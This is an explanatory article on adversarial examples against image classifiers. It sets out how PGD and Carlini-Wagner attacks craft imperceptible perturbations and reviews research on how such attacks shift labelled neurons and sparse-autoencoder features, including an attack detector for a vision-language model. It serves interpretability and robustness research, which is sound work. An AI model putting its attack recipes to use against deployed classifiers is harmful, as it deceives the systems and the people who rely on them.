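# Explaining adversarial examples through individual neurons

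## Adversarial examples, units and how a unit gets its label

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output for it. In the best-known cases, an attacker adds a pattern, called a perturbation, to a photograph. The pattern is often too faint for a person to notice, but an image classifier that had put the photograph in the right class now puts it in an unrelated one. Some explanations of these errors start from the training data or from the geometry of the space of possible images. Others start from the individual neurons inside the network. Many neurons in an image classifier respond to things a person can name, such as snow or wheels, so an attack might work by switching such neurons on and off, and a few of them might account for the error.

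Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also raised the first doubt about explaining such examples through individual neurons, arguing that a single neuron carries no more meaning than an arbitrary mixture of neurons. If they are right about neurons, a neuron-by-neuron explanation of an attack deserves no more attention than one based on any other quantities inside the network.

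Their evidence for the attacks was strong. For each image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that would make the network assign it to a class they had chosen. They succeeded on every image they tried, both with small classifiers of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and with AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photographs. Random noise was much less effective. The classifier still got 51% of the digits right under noise so heavy that they were hardly readable (a standard deviation of 1), while adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. The perturbations also carried over between models. Digits altered to fool one small network produced a 20.3% error rate in a second, smaller one, while somewhat larger random noise produced no errors.

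### Attacks, budgets and adversarial training

A classifier computes a score called a logit for each class, then converts the logits into probabilities. It outputs the class with the highest logit, and the margin is the difference between that logit and a rival class's logit. An untargeted attack succeeds when any wrong class gets the highest logit, while a targeted attack succeeds only when a class chosen beforehand does, such as "bedroom" for a photograph of a ski slope.

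An attacker's perturbation must stay within a budget, written ε, or the attacker could swap the picture for another. The budget depends on how size is measured. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual measures. L2 is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, and L0 is the number of altered pixels. L2 and L∞ can rank perturbations very differently. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Shifting every number by 8/255 gives a perturbation of size 0.03 under L∞ and about 12 under L2, while switching one number from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 under both. An L∞ budget therefore allows a faint change everywhere, while an L2 budget leaves room for a strong change in a few places. Carlini and Wagner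 don't claim that any of these distances matches human perception exactly.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes the budget as fixed and makes the error as large as possible within it. It uses the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. In the L∞ version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used, the algorithm starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the update

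xₜ₊₁ = Project( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ Loss(xₜ, y)) )

where y is the correct class and α a small step. "Project" means that any pixel value which has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the limit. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. Restarting from 100,000 random points around the same image, they ended at many different perturbations with nearly the same loss, and conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. For a targeted attack, the same procedure lowers the loss for the chosen class.

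The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round: it fixes the wrong answer and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces it. The L2 version minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max( highest other logit − target logit, 0 )

where δ is the perturbation. The second term is positive as long as some other class leads the target and falls to zero once the target has caught up. The constant c sets how much that term counts against the size of δ. If c is too small, the attack rarely succeeds, and if it is too large, the perturbation grows bigger than it needs to be, so the algorithm finds a value by binary search. To keep every pixel value valid it writes each one as ½(tanh w + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimises w. An optional setting, κ, makes it continue until the target leads by a chosen margin. The attack made its name by breaking defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the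 success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner succeeded on 100% of images, which is a good reason to be careful with any defence that has only faced attacks older than itself.

Adversarial training uses attacks to make a model harder to fool. For each batch of training images, it runs PGD against the current model, replaces the original images with the altered ones, keeps the correct classes, and updates the weights. Formally, training minimises the average over images of the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues used this method to reach 87.3% accuracy on clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 45.8% under their hardest PGD attack with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Those figures are now dated. They also found that training on a weaker attack that takes one large step gave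 no resistance to PGD at large budgets, because the network overfitted to the narrow set of examples that such an attack produces. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing and gave every image the same class.

### From an activation map to a class score

A convolutional network processes an image in layers, and each layer holds a set of filters, which are small arrays of learned weights. The network slides each filter over the output of the layer below and computes a number at each position, higher where the local pattern fits the filter better. The resulting grid is the filter's activation map. A filter together with its map is a convolutional unit, or channel. VGG-16, a network common in this research, has 13 convolutional layers. The last, conv5_3, contains 512 units with maps of 14 by 14 positions. Usage varies, and *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues,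 2022), a survey of interpretability research, applies the word "neuron" both to elements of these maps and to the single-valued units of fully connected layers.

How a map affects the class scores is easiest to see in a variant of AlexNet that Zhou, Bau and colleagues built for *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). It averages each of the 768 maps in its last convolutional layer to one number, and a single fully connected layer turns those numbers into class scores. Each logit is then a weighted sum of average activations. Suppose a unit that responds to snow has a weight of 0.8 for "ski resort" and −0.2 for "bedroom". An attack that lowers the unit's average activation by 5 lowers the ski-resort logit by 4 and raises the bedroom logit by 1, so ski resort's lead over bedroom shrinks by 5. VGG-16 and the standard AlexNet have three fully connected layers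 between the last maps and the output, so the effect of changing one unit depends on the other units' activations.

A unit doesn't have to be a single filter. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any part of a network whose activation is a single number computed from the input. A direction in a layer is therefore also a unit. If φ(x) is the list of the layer's activations on input x, and v is a list of weights of the same length, then the activation along v is the weighted sum ⟨φ(x), v⟩. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

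A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds a large set of directions by training. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few terms:

activation ≈ b + f₁(x)·n₁ + f₂(x)·n₂ + …

Each n is a fixed direction of unit length, each f(x) measures how much of that direction is present for the input x, and b is a constant. Sparsity means that nearly all the f values are zero for any one input. Each direction with its f value is an SAE feature and can be labeled and studied like any other unit. Researchers use SAEs because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, possibly because a layer represents more features than it has dimensions (superposition). *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies the method to CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space. The image encoder in this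 case is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches instead of sliding filters over it. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that SAE features suit interpretation and control better than a model's raw features.

### How network dissection assigns a label

Saying that a unit "detects snow" requires a rule for matching units to words. The standard rule for image models is network dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Network Dissection* (2017). *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used the following version.

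1. Run a large set of images through the network, record the unit's activation map for each and enlarge the maps to a higher resolution by interpolation.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 1% of positions, counted over all images. Positions above it form the unit's active region.
3. For each concept in a fixed vocabulary, obtain a mask that marks where the concept appears in each image.
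4. Compute the intersection over union (IoU) of active region and mask, and give the unit the concept with the highest IoU as its label.

The 2017 version set the threshold at the top 0.5% and took its masks from Broden, a collection of images that people had annotated with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. The 2020 version replaced the human annotation with a segmentation model, a network that marks objects pixel by pixel, and scored 1,825 concepts. Both versions disregarded matches with an IoU below 4%.

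In a made-up example, 100 images of 100 by 100 pixels contain a million positions. The unit's active region is the top 1%, or 10,000 positions. "Snow" covers 30,000 positions, 6,000 of which are in the active region. The union is therefore 10,000 + 30,000 − 6,000 = 34,000 positions, and the IoU is 6,000 / 34,000, or 17.6%.

| Concept | Pixels with the concept | Overlap with active region | Union | IoU |
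|---|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 30,000 | 6,000 | 34,000 | 17.6% |
| white (colour) | 200,000 | 7,000 | 203,000 | 3.4% |
| chairlift | 1,000 | 800 | 10,200 | 7.8% |

The unit gets the label "snow". "White" covers more of the active region, but most white pixels leave the unit inactive, and these pixels enlarge the union and lower its IoU. "Chairlift" has 80% of its pixels in the active region, but they cover very little of it. IoU values in this literature look low because the active region is always 1% of positions. A concept that covers 20% of all positions therefore cannot score above 5%, even if it includes the whole active region.

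Bau and colleagues studied a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They found units in conv5_3 matching 51 classes of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Unit 150 matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%, although none of the 365 classes is "airplane". On ImageNet photographs, which the network had not seen in training, a threshold on the unit's peak activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%. This accuracy is much better evidence for the label than the IoU, particularly since the segmentation model that supplied the masks is imprecise, with an average IoU of 23.4% on objects.

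Human raters agree with the labels fairly often in the upper layers and less often in the lower ones. Zhou and colleagues showed raters the image patches that most excited each AlexNet unit and asked whether a phrase described most of them. Among units in the last convolutional layer with an agreed interpretation, raters accepted 71% of the dissection labels and 91% of the human-written labels. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The vocabulary also limits the labels, because a unit that consistently responds to something the list has no word for still gets a poor score.

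IoU has held up well under testing. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 ways of scoring an explanation by deliberately damaging good labels. They deleted half of a concept's positive labels at random, or added as many false ones as there were true ones, and checked whether the score fell. IoU fell in about 94% of cases after deletion and in nearly all cases after addition. Recall, their name for the share of highly activating inputs that contain the concept, never fell when they added false labels. It cannot distinguish a correct label from one that is too general, and in the table above it would score "white" higher than "snow". They regard passing these tests as a minimum requirement, and on units whose true concept they knew, correlation with the full range of activations did better than IoU. A likely reason is that the threshold discards information. A dissection label describes only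 what happens in the top 1% of a unit's range, which matters when an attack pushes a unit up or down by a moderate amount.

### Single units against random directions

Szegedy and colleagues based their doubt about single units on a comparison with random directions in activation space. For a given unit, they collected the held-out images that activated it most and found that the images shared some visible property, such as a round stroke at the bottom of a digit. They then collected the images with the largest ⟨φ(x), v⟩ for a random direction v, and these also shared properties, such as a loop at the lower left. They saw the same thing on AlexNet with photographs. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and that the individual units are not a privileged way to divide it up.

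Bau and colleagues tested that conclusion on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They applied a random rotation Q, which replaces the units with 256 random mixtures of them at right angles to one another. If all directions were equally meaningful, dissection should find about as many concepts after the rotation as before, but it found 80% fewer. The number of concepts fell further as the rotation increased from partial to full. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet objects. The count dropped in both, more steeply in the scene network, which had more labelled units to begin with.

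I find the two results easier to reconcile than they first appear.

Judging a unit by its most activating images repeats the recall test, which a direction can pass while ignoring most instances of the concept. Zhou and colleagues found such cases. The top images for one rotated direction looked like a consistent set of heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. Szegedy and colleagues had themselves noted that top images do not explain behaviour on the rest of the inputs. However, dissection only counts concepts named in its vocabulary, so with Broden it would not count a direction that responds to lower-left loops. The rotation experiment shows that single units in these networks line up with human words far better than random directions do, but not that random directions respond to nothing coherent.

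The rotation in this experiment loses no information. Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers of an AlexNet on rotated activations and reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% without the rotation. If the next layer instead first undoes the rotation, the network computes exactly the same output for every image, so it has the same adversarial examples. A rotation can therefore remove most of the labelled units from a network without changing its vulnerability. Readable units may still be a good place to observe an attack's effects, but their readability is not evidence that they cause it to succeed.

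Comparisons with random directions have since raised doubts about SAE features. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the trained ones, and did about as well when the researchers used features to edit a model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). On artificial data with known features, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while accounting for around 71% of the variance. On these measures, trained SAE features hardly differ from the random baselines, although convolutional units had clearly outperformed random directions.

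A label obtained on ordinary images is therefore only a small part of explaining an attack. The explanation must also establish which units the perturbation changes, whether those changes cause the wrong answer or merely accompany it, and whether the label "snow" still describes what a unit responds to when the image is adversarial.

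## What an attack does to labelled units

After labelling the units of a VGG-16 scene classifier by dissection, Bau and colleagues looked for the ones that an attack changes. They first measured how much each of the 365 scene classes depends on each of the 512 units in conv5_3, the last convolutional layer. They then attacked photographs and recorded how the most important units changed.

### Which units a class depends on

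They removed a unit by setting its entire activation map to zero, without retraining or otherwise changing the network. A unit's importance for a class is the accuracy the network loses on that class when the unit is removed. They measured accuracy with a two-way test, in which the network has to distinguish the class from all the others and guessing scores 50%. They ranked the units on training images and tested the removals on held-out images, so quirks of the test set couldn't affect the ranking.

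The intact network scored 81.4% on "ski resort". Removing the four most important units for this class, labelled snow, mountain, house and tree, lowered the score to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When Bau and colleagues instead kept those 20 units and removed the other 492, the network still scored 77.7% on "ski resort", but its accuracy over all classes dropped to 2.1%, compared with 0.27% by chance.

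The two-way score probably understates the damage. It averages the share of ski resorts that the network recognises and the share of other scenes that it correctly keeps out of the class. With 365 classes to choose from, a network rarely calls a kitchen a ski resort, so the second share is likely to be near 100%. On that assumption, the intact network recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and the network without the 20 units recognises only 7%. This would also explain how a network that is nearly useless overall can score 77.7% on ski resorts, since a kitchen mistaken for an office still counts as correctly kept out of the class.

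Other classes behaved similarly. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered the two-way score to 53.0% on average, while removing the 492 least important lowered it by 3.6 points. The classes share many of these units in different combinations. Units that ranked among the top four for many classes matched their concepts better, as measured by IoU, than units that mattered to one class or none.

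### From ski resort to bedroom

Bau and colleagues then used the Carlini-Wagner attack to make the network classify a photograph of a ski resort as "bedroom". They took the four most important units for each of the two classes, eight in total, and measured how the attack changed each unit's peak activation, the highest value anywhere in its map. Peak activation fell in the snow, mountain, house and tree units. It rose in units for beds, people's heads and sofas, in places where the photograph showed none of these things.

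They repeated the measurement on 1,000 images, attacked towards various wrong classes. As in the ski resort example, the units that changed most were, on average, the few that mattered most to the original or target class.

The average is harder to interpret than the single case. It uses the absolute size of each change, so it doesn't show that units for the original class generally fall and units for the target class generally rise. Units also differ in their range. Setting a unit to zero removes more activation if the unit often reaches 40 than if it rarely exceeds 4, and the unit with the larger range can also change more under attack. That unit would tend to rank high on both importance and activation change, even if the attack moved every unit by the same fraction of its usual range. Dividing each change by the unit's normal spread would remove this effect. Peak activation also misses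 changes in area, since a snow unit can keep its peak on one bright patch but stop responding to the rest of the slope.

There is also some evidence that features of the original object survive the attack. *HINT* (2022) describes concept classifiers, which use a network's feature maps to locate a concept in an image. It used PGD to make a network misclassify various images as "bird" and then applied the bird classifier to them. On a coffee mug, the classifier highlighted the only pointed shape in the picture, which suggests that the attack had built on something already there. On an attacked photograph of a lion, the mammal classifier highlighted most of the face, much as it had before the attack. These are only a few examples, and "mammal" is a broader concept than "lion", so the evidence for a lion in particular may have weakened. Still, they don't fit a simple account in which an attack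 replaces one set of concepts with another.

### Promotion and suppression

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, gave this pattern a name, the promotion-suppression effect: an attack suppresses the evidence for the true class and promotes the evidence for the target. They measured it first in the pixels. They divided each image into squares of 13 by 13 pixels, deleted the perturbation from one square at a time, and watched two logits:

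d_true = (true-class logit without the square's perturbation) − (true-class logit with it)

d_target = (target logit with the square's perturbation) − (target logit without it)

r = log₂( d_target / d_true )

If r is above 1, the perturbation in the square raises the target logit more than twice as much as it lowers the true one, and Xu and colleagues call it promotion-dominated. If r is below −1, the perturbation is suppression-dominated, and between −1 and 1 it is balanced. Suppose an image of a badger has been attacked so that the model classifies it as "computer", and removing the perturbation from one square raises the badger logit by 0.5 and lowers the computer logit by 2. Then r = log₂ 4 = 2, so the perturbation in that square mainly promotes "computer". The same was true of most squares in Xu and colleagues' own badger example.

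Attacking by suppression alone requires larger distortions. Xu and colleagues attacked a picture of a flatworm so that it would be classified as a "knot", but allowed changes only in the region that mattered most for recognising the flatworm. The strongest distortion in any square then had to rise from 0.25 to 1.2. They also found that much of an ordinary perturbation is unnecessary. On one ResNet, the Carlini-Wagner attack altered about 268,000 pixel values per image. When they restricted it to the most influential squares, it altered about 21,000 and still succeeded every time, while the L2 size of the perturbation rose only slightly, from 0.697 to 0.727.

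For the units inside the network, they used a ResNet-152, attacked the Broden images with untargeted PGD, and measured each unit's activation change as

v(k) = E ‖ M_k(x) − M_k(x′) ‖₂

Here x is the clean image, x′ is the attacked one and E is the average over pairs of images. M_k is a grid of ones and zeros marking the unit's active region, with a one wherever the activation is in the unit's top 5%. Two such grids differ only where a position has switched on or off, so the norm of their difference is the square root of the number of switched positions. If an attack removes 100 positions from a unit's active region and adds 100 elsewhere, the pair contributes √200, or about 14.

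Using regions instead of raw activations removes the problem of units with different ranges. But v(k) misses any change that doesn't cross the threshold, and it gives a unit that switched off the same value as one that switched on. The square root also gives higher values to units whose changes are spread over many images. A unit that switches 100 positions in each of four images averages 10, while one that switches 400 positions in only one of the four averages 5. A detector for a common texture therefore tends to score higher than a detector for a rare object.

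Xu and colleagues then tested whether the units with the highest v(k) are also more interpretable. They took the N most-changed units in a layer, with N between 10 and 100, added up their interpretability scores, and compared the total with totals for N units drawn at random. The p-value is the probability that a random draw has a total at least as high. It was below 0.05 for most of the combinations of layer and N they tested. The link was clearer for larger N, and in the two deeper layers than in the two shallower ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that attacks change shallow units too subtly for the effect to show. Among the 100 most-changed units, colour and texture detectors were the most common in the lower layers, while the higher layers had more object and part detectors.

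Xu and colleagues used an unusual measure of interpretability in this test, scoring each unit by its average IoU over all concepts, not by its IoU for the best match. A unit with an IoU of 5% for each of three unrelated concepts therefore scores higher than a unit with 12% for one concept and zero for the rest, although the second has the cleaner label. The comparison between layers is also uneven, because a hundred units are 39% of the shallowest layer tested, which has 256, but only 5% of the deepest, which has 2,048. In the shallow layer, the "most-changed" group includes many units that changed only moderately, and this alone could weaken the link. A p-value also doesn't give the size of the difference, only how unlikely it would be by chance.

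Their two worked examples are closer to the ski resort example. When they altered an image of a table lamp so that the network classified it as a "studio couch", a lamp unit in the last convolutional layer lost its active region and a sofa unit gained one. A unit for the colour orange in a much lower layer also weakened. When they altered an image of an airliner so that it was classified as a "seashore", the airplane unit weakened and a beach unit became active, but a low-level unit for blue stayed active on both images. They point out that blue suits both classes, since the sky behind the plane and the sea are both blue.

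### How much of the result is built in

An attack succeeds by changing class scores, and class scores come from units. It would be strange if the units that feed the scores stayed where they were. In a network whose logits are weighted sums of averaged maps, the shift from ski resort towards bedroom is

shift = Σ (w_bedroom,u − w_ski,u) · Δa_u

where the sum runs over all units u, Δa_u is the activation change and each w is the unit's weight for a class. Any successful attack must make this sum large enough to close the original gap, so it has to lower units that favour ski resort or raise units that favour bedroom. If an attacker could set the activations directly, the smallest change under L2 that achieved a given shift would move each unit in proportion to its weight difference. The units that matter most to the two classes would then change most, which is what Bau and colleagues found.

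In VGG-16, no fixed weights connect a conv5_3 unit to a logit, but for small changes the logit's gradient with respect to the unit serves the same role. The Carlini-Wagner loss is a difference between logits, so lowering it tends to change the units that affect those logits most. Changes in important units on attacked images are therefore only weak evidence for any particular theory of why the attack was possible.

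A few important units stood out, which is a real finding about this network because the attack's goal does not require it. An attacker controls pixels, not activations, and could in principle produce the same shift through slight changes in hundreds of minor units, with the snow and bed units hardly involved. But an average change doesn't show how much of the shift the important units account for. Suppose a layer has 512 units, and four important ones each change by 5, with a weight difference of 0.2. They contribute 4 × 5 × 0.2 = 4 to the shift. The other 508 each change by only 0.5, with a weight difference of 0.03 in the direction that helps the attack, and together they contribute 508 × 0.5 × 0.03 ≈ 7.6. A graph of average changes would single out the four units because they changed ten times as much as the others, yet they account for only about a third of the shift.

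In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) guarded against this circularity. They studied vision transformers and treated each class's list of weights in the final layer as a direction with a known label. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the perturbation pushed the image towards each class, and compared this with how far that class's direction pointed along the line from the source class to the target. They left out the source and target classes because the attack's objective fixes those two values "by construction" and including them would inflate the correlation.

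The attacks also affected classes that had no part in the objective. When an attack turned a truck into a "car", it also suppressed "horse" and raised "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation over the remaining classes was 0.89 in a network whose last representation the researchers had limited to two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions, one for each class. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. The 0.89 comes from an artificial case, since the two-dimensional network classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. In the networks with more dimensions, the attacks acted mainly along the source and target directions, and much less of the pattern remained after the researchers excluded the changes that the objective dictates.

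The link Xu and colleagues found between activation change and interpretability may be a side effect of how important the units are. Bau and colleagues found that units important to many classes tend to be the interpretable ones. If an attack must move important units, and important units have clearer labels, then the most-changed units will have clearer labels even though nothing in PGD refers to human concepts. This remains a conjecture because the two groups used different networks and different interpretability scores. Comparing units of equal importance would test it.

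Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, studied the question of shares using directions instead of single channels. They made about 42,000 attacked images, using three kinds of targeted attack on five convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. At several depths, they computed the cosine similarity between the clean and the attacked activations, which is 1 when the two patterns are proportional. The similarity fell increasingly fast towards the output, which they call a "snowball effect". In the last layers of ResNet-50 and MobileNet, it fell to about 0.2 for PGD and a closely related attack.

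A cosine that low means the layer's activation pattern bears little resemblance to the original, but it doesn't show how many units are responsible. Large increases in a few units could produce it, and so could moderate changes throughout the layer. PGD also keeps changing the input after the classification has flipped, so some of this change may not be needed to cause the error.

Mikriukov and colleagues also broke the perturbation's effect on a layer into linear components, each a fixed mixture of channels, and found that only a subset was mainly responsible for the attack's success. For a given target class, those components were similar across source classes and attacks. Like the badger example, this suggests that attacks succeed more by promoting features of the target class than by suppressing features of the original class. The attack's objective probably contributes here too, because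 a targeted attack is set up to raise a specific class's score. Raising that score helps the target class beat every other class, while lowering the original class's score helps it beat only that one.

Most importantly, neither Bau and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues restored the changed units to their clean values. Bau and colleagues removed units on clean images and only observed them on attacked ones. Xu and colleagues deleted parts of the perturbation and saw the logits recover, but they deleted them from the pixels, where changing one square can affect every unit in the network. They also switched off ten sensitive units as a possible defence, but this does not return the units to their clean values. Activation patching would. One would run the attacked image of the ski resort through the network, replace the maps of the eight units with their maps from the clean photograph, and check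 the output. If the output returned to "ski resort", the changes in those units would be necessary for the error. If it were still "bedroom", the changes in other units would be enough to cause the error. Other researchers also dispute that the units' labels hold on attacked images at all.

### Vision transformers and sparse autoencoder features

Most of the experiments so far used convolutional channels. SAE features are the obvious units for repeating them on transformers, but an SAE is trained on ordinary images and might fail to represent what an attack adds. Stevinson and colleagues checked this in a preliminary study of CLIP's image encoder, a ViT-B/32 with 12 layers. Their SAEs represented each layer's 768 activations with 49,152 features. The researchers used 10,000 images that the model classified correctly when clean and wrongly after an L∞ attack with ε = 0.02. They replaced one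 layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, then ran the rest of the model.

| Images | No SAE | SAE at layer 2 | SAE at layer 5 | SAE at layer 8 | SAE at layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Attacked | 0% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| Random noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |

The attack nearly always still worked after the reconstruction, so the SAE features must carry enough of its effect to cause the error. At layer 11, the reconstruction corrected the classification of 11% of the attacked images, but it is less faithful there and also caused errors on 14% of the clean ones. Stevinson and colleagues also compared how many features were active on clean, attacked and noisy images, and how far the sets overlapped. They describe this as a feasibility study and do not name the features that changed, so no features comparable to the snow and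 bed units have been identified yet.

Researchers have also used SAE features to find out what attacked images have in common. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) introduces SAEgis, which detects attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images. SAEgis uses SAEs with 32,768 features each. For every image, a feature's score is its peak activation multiplied by log(1 + n), where n is the number of image patches on which it is active. The researchers ranked the features by their average score on attacked images minus their average score on clean ones. They needed at least the top 128 features to catch attacks reliably, and concluded that attacks show up in many features jointly rather than in isolated ones.

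This is compatible with a few units being decisive, because the method ranks features by their average rise over attacked images with different contents. A feature for beds that rises only when the target is a bedroom would therefore rank low, and features that fall under attack are not ranked. The top-ranked features are those that attacks raise whatever the image shows, and many of them were the same for everyday photographs and medical images.

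How well these features carried over from one attack to another depended on the layer. The researchers chose features using an older attack and tested them on a newer one, M-Attack. On one set of natural images, features from the first block of the vision encoder detected 91% of the attacked images, while features from the layer that passes visual information to the language model detected only 35%. The low-level traces of a perturbation therefore seem to be more alike across attacks than the changes it causes in later layers. This fits with Xu and colleagues' finding that object concepts appear mainly in deep layers.

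For text, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the Jaccard index to compare the 20 most active features on a clean input with those on an adversarial one. The index is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either, so two sets of 20 with ten features in common score 10/30, or 0.33. In the worst-affected layer, the index fell by 73% under minor perturbations and by 95% under major ones. The leading features can therefore change a great deal, but this does not prove that the features are at fault. The paper notes that the model may also behave differently on the altered input, in which case its features ought to change.

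Features can also change without causing an error. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on blurred photographs, which raised its accuracy on new blurred photographs from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. They trained SAEs on the model before and after fine-tuning, and measured how similar the features of a clean patch were to those of the same patch with blur. The similarities had almost the same distribution in both models, so blur changed the features about as much after fine-tuning as before, even though the model made fewer mistakes. Blur is not an optimised attack, and the model classifies from a separate token that a comparison of patches may not capture. Still, the result is a reason not to judge how much a change in features harms the answer by the size of that change.

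## Whether a unit's label still holds on attacked images

In the ski resort example, a unit labelled "bed" became more active on a photograph with no bed in it. The unit got this label because its activity overlapped with real beds in ordinary photographs. That overlap doesn't establish what the unit responds to in an image that an algorithm has altered to change the network's answer, so the increased activity isn't enough to conclude that the attack made the network detect a bed.

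### Bird units without birds

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, compared what units respond to in clean and attacked images. They started from two hypotheses. In an attacked photograph of a bird, the bird units might still respond to the bird, and the mistake would arise later, when the network combines the units' responses. Alternatively, the bird units might no longer respond to the bird at all.

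They attacked AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together by minimising

λ · ‖x\* − x‖₂ + Σ Lossᵢ(x\*, y\*)

where x is the clean image, x\* the attacked one and y\* the target class. The sum runs over the three networks, so a single perturbation had to fool all of them. Dong and colleagues did this for each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, with the ten classes that the networks considered least likely as targets. That gave them 500,000 attacked images. VGG-16 classified 68.2% of the clean images correctly, but only 0.3% of the attacked ones.

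For every unit, they then collected the 1% of images that activated it most, 500 clean and 5,000 attacked. On clean images, unit 147 in the last pooling layer of VGG-16 looked like a detector of bird heads. Its top attacked images showed many kinds of objects, most of which the network had misclassified as birds. The unit did not fire on attacked photographs of birds. Dong and colleagues concluded that such units are "dummy" detectors, which respond to patches associated with a particular output class and not to the object itself.

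To check this over many units, they compared the classes in the two collections. Let p list the share of a unit's top clean images that belongs to each class. Let q do the same for the true classes of its top attacked images, and q̃ for their target classes. Then

CS₁ = pᵀCq / √(pᵀCp · qᵀCq)

CS₂ = pᵀCq̃ / √(pᵀCp · q̃ᵀCq̃)

CS₁ is high if the unit responds to the same kinds of object before and after the attack, and CS₂ is high if it responds to the class the attack targeted. The matrix C gives related classes partial credit of exp(−d²/2), where d is the number of steps between two classes in WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a tree. The credit is 1 for the same class, 0.14 at two steps and 0.0003 at four, so in practice only closely related classes count.

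The quantity pᵀCp also measured how specific a unit is. A unit for birds scored 0.17, while one for yellow objects scored lower, at 0.05, because yellow things appear in many unrelated classes. Five volunteers judged 2,000 pairs of units by eye, and each agreed with this score in 84–89% of cases.

As the score rose, CS₁ fell and CS₂ rose. Units that looked more like object detectors on clean images had responses to attacked images that followed the target class more and the content less. The high CS₁ of the less specific units is weaker evidence than it seems, because if a unit's top images come from hundreds of classes in both collections, the two lists of shares will look alike whether or not the unit still responds to yellow.

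The attack's design also accounts for part of the pattern. Dong and colleagues targeted the least likely classes, so they would rarely have attacked a bird image towards another kind of bird, and a bird unit could hardly score well on both measures. As in the ski resort example, the attack's goal partly determines which units become less active. The result still shows that the label "bird head" gives wrong predictions on these images, but not whether the unit was ever a bird detector.

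Dong and colleagues looked at whole layers as well, using distances between activations in the last convolutional layer:

r₁ = (average distance from the attacked image to clean images of its true class) / (average distance between clean images of that class)

r₂ = (average distance from the attacked image to clean images of the target class) / (average distance between clean images of the two classes)

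| Network | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| VGG-16 | 1.26 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 0.76 |

An r₁ above 1 means that the attacked image is further from its own class than members of that class are from one another. An r₂ below 1 means that it has moved towards the target. The two ratios have different denominators, so comparing them doesn't show which class is closer. If clean images of different classes in VGG-16 were 1.4 times as far apart as images of the same class, an attacked image would be 1.26 times the same-class distance from its own class and 0.73 × 1.4 = 1.02 times that distance from the target, so it would be closer to the target. If the factor were 2, it would be 1.46 times that distance from the target and still closer to its own class.

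Another of their measurements suggests that attacked images often produce activations unlike those of typical images in the target class. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class's activations on clean images, then scored new images by how well their activations fitted the distribution for the class the network had assigned. The score separated attacked from clean images with an AUC of 0.82 for AlexNet, 0.85 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-18. The AUC is the probability that a random attacked image scores as more unusual than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance.

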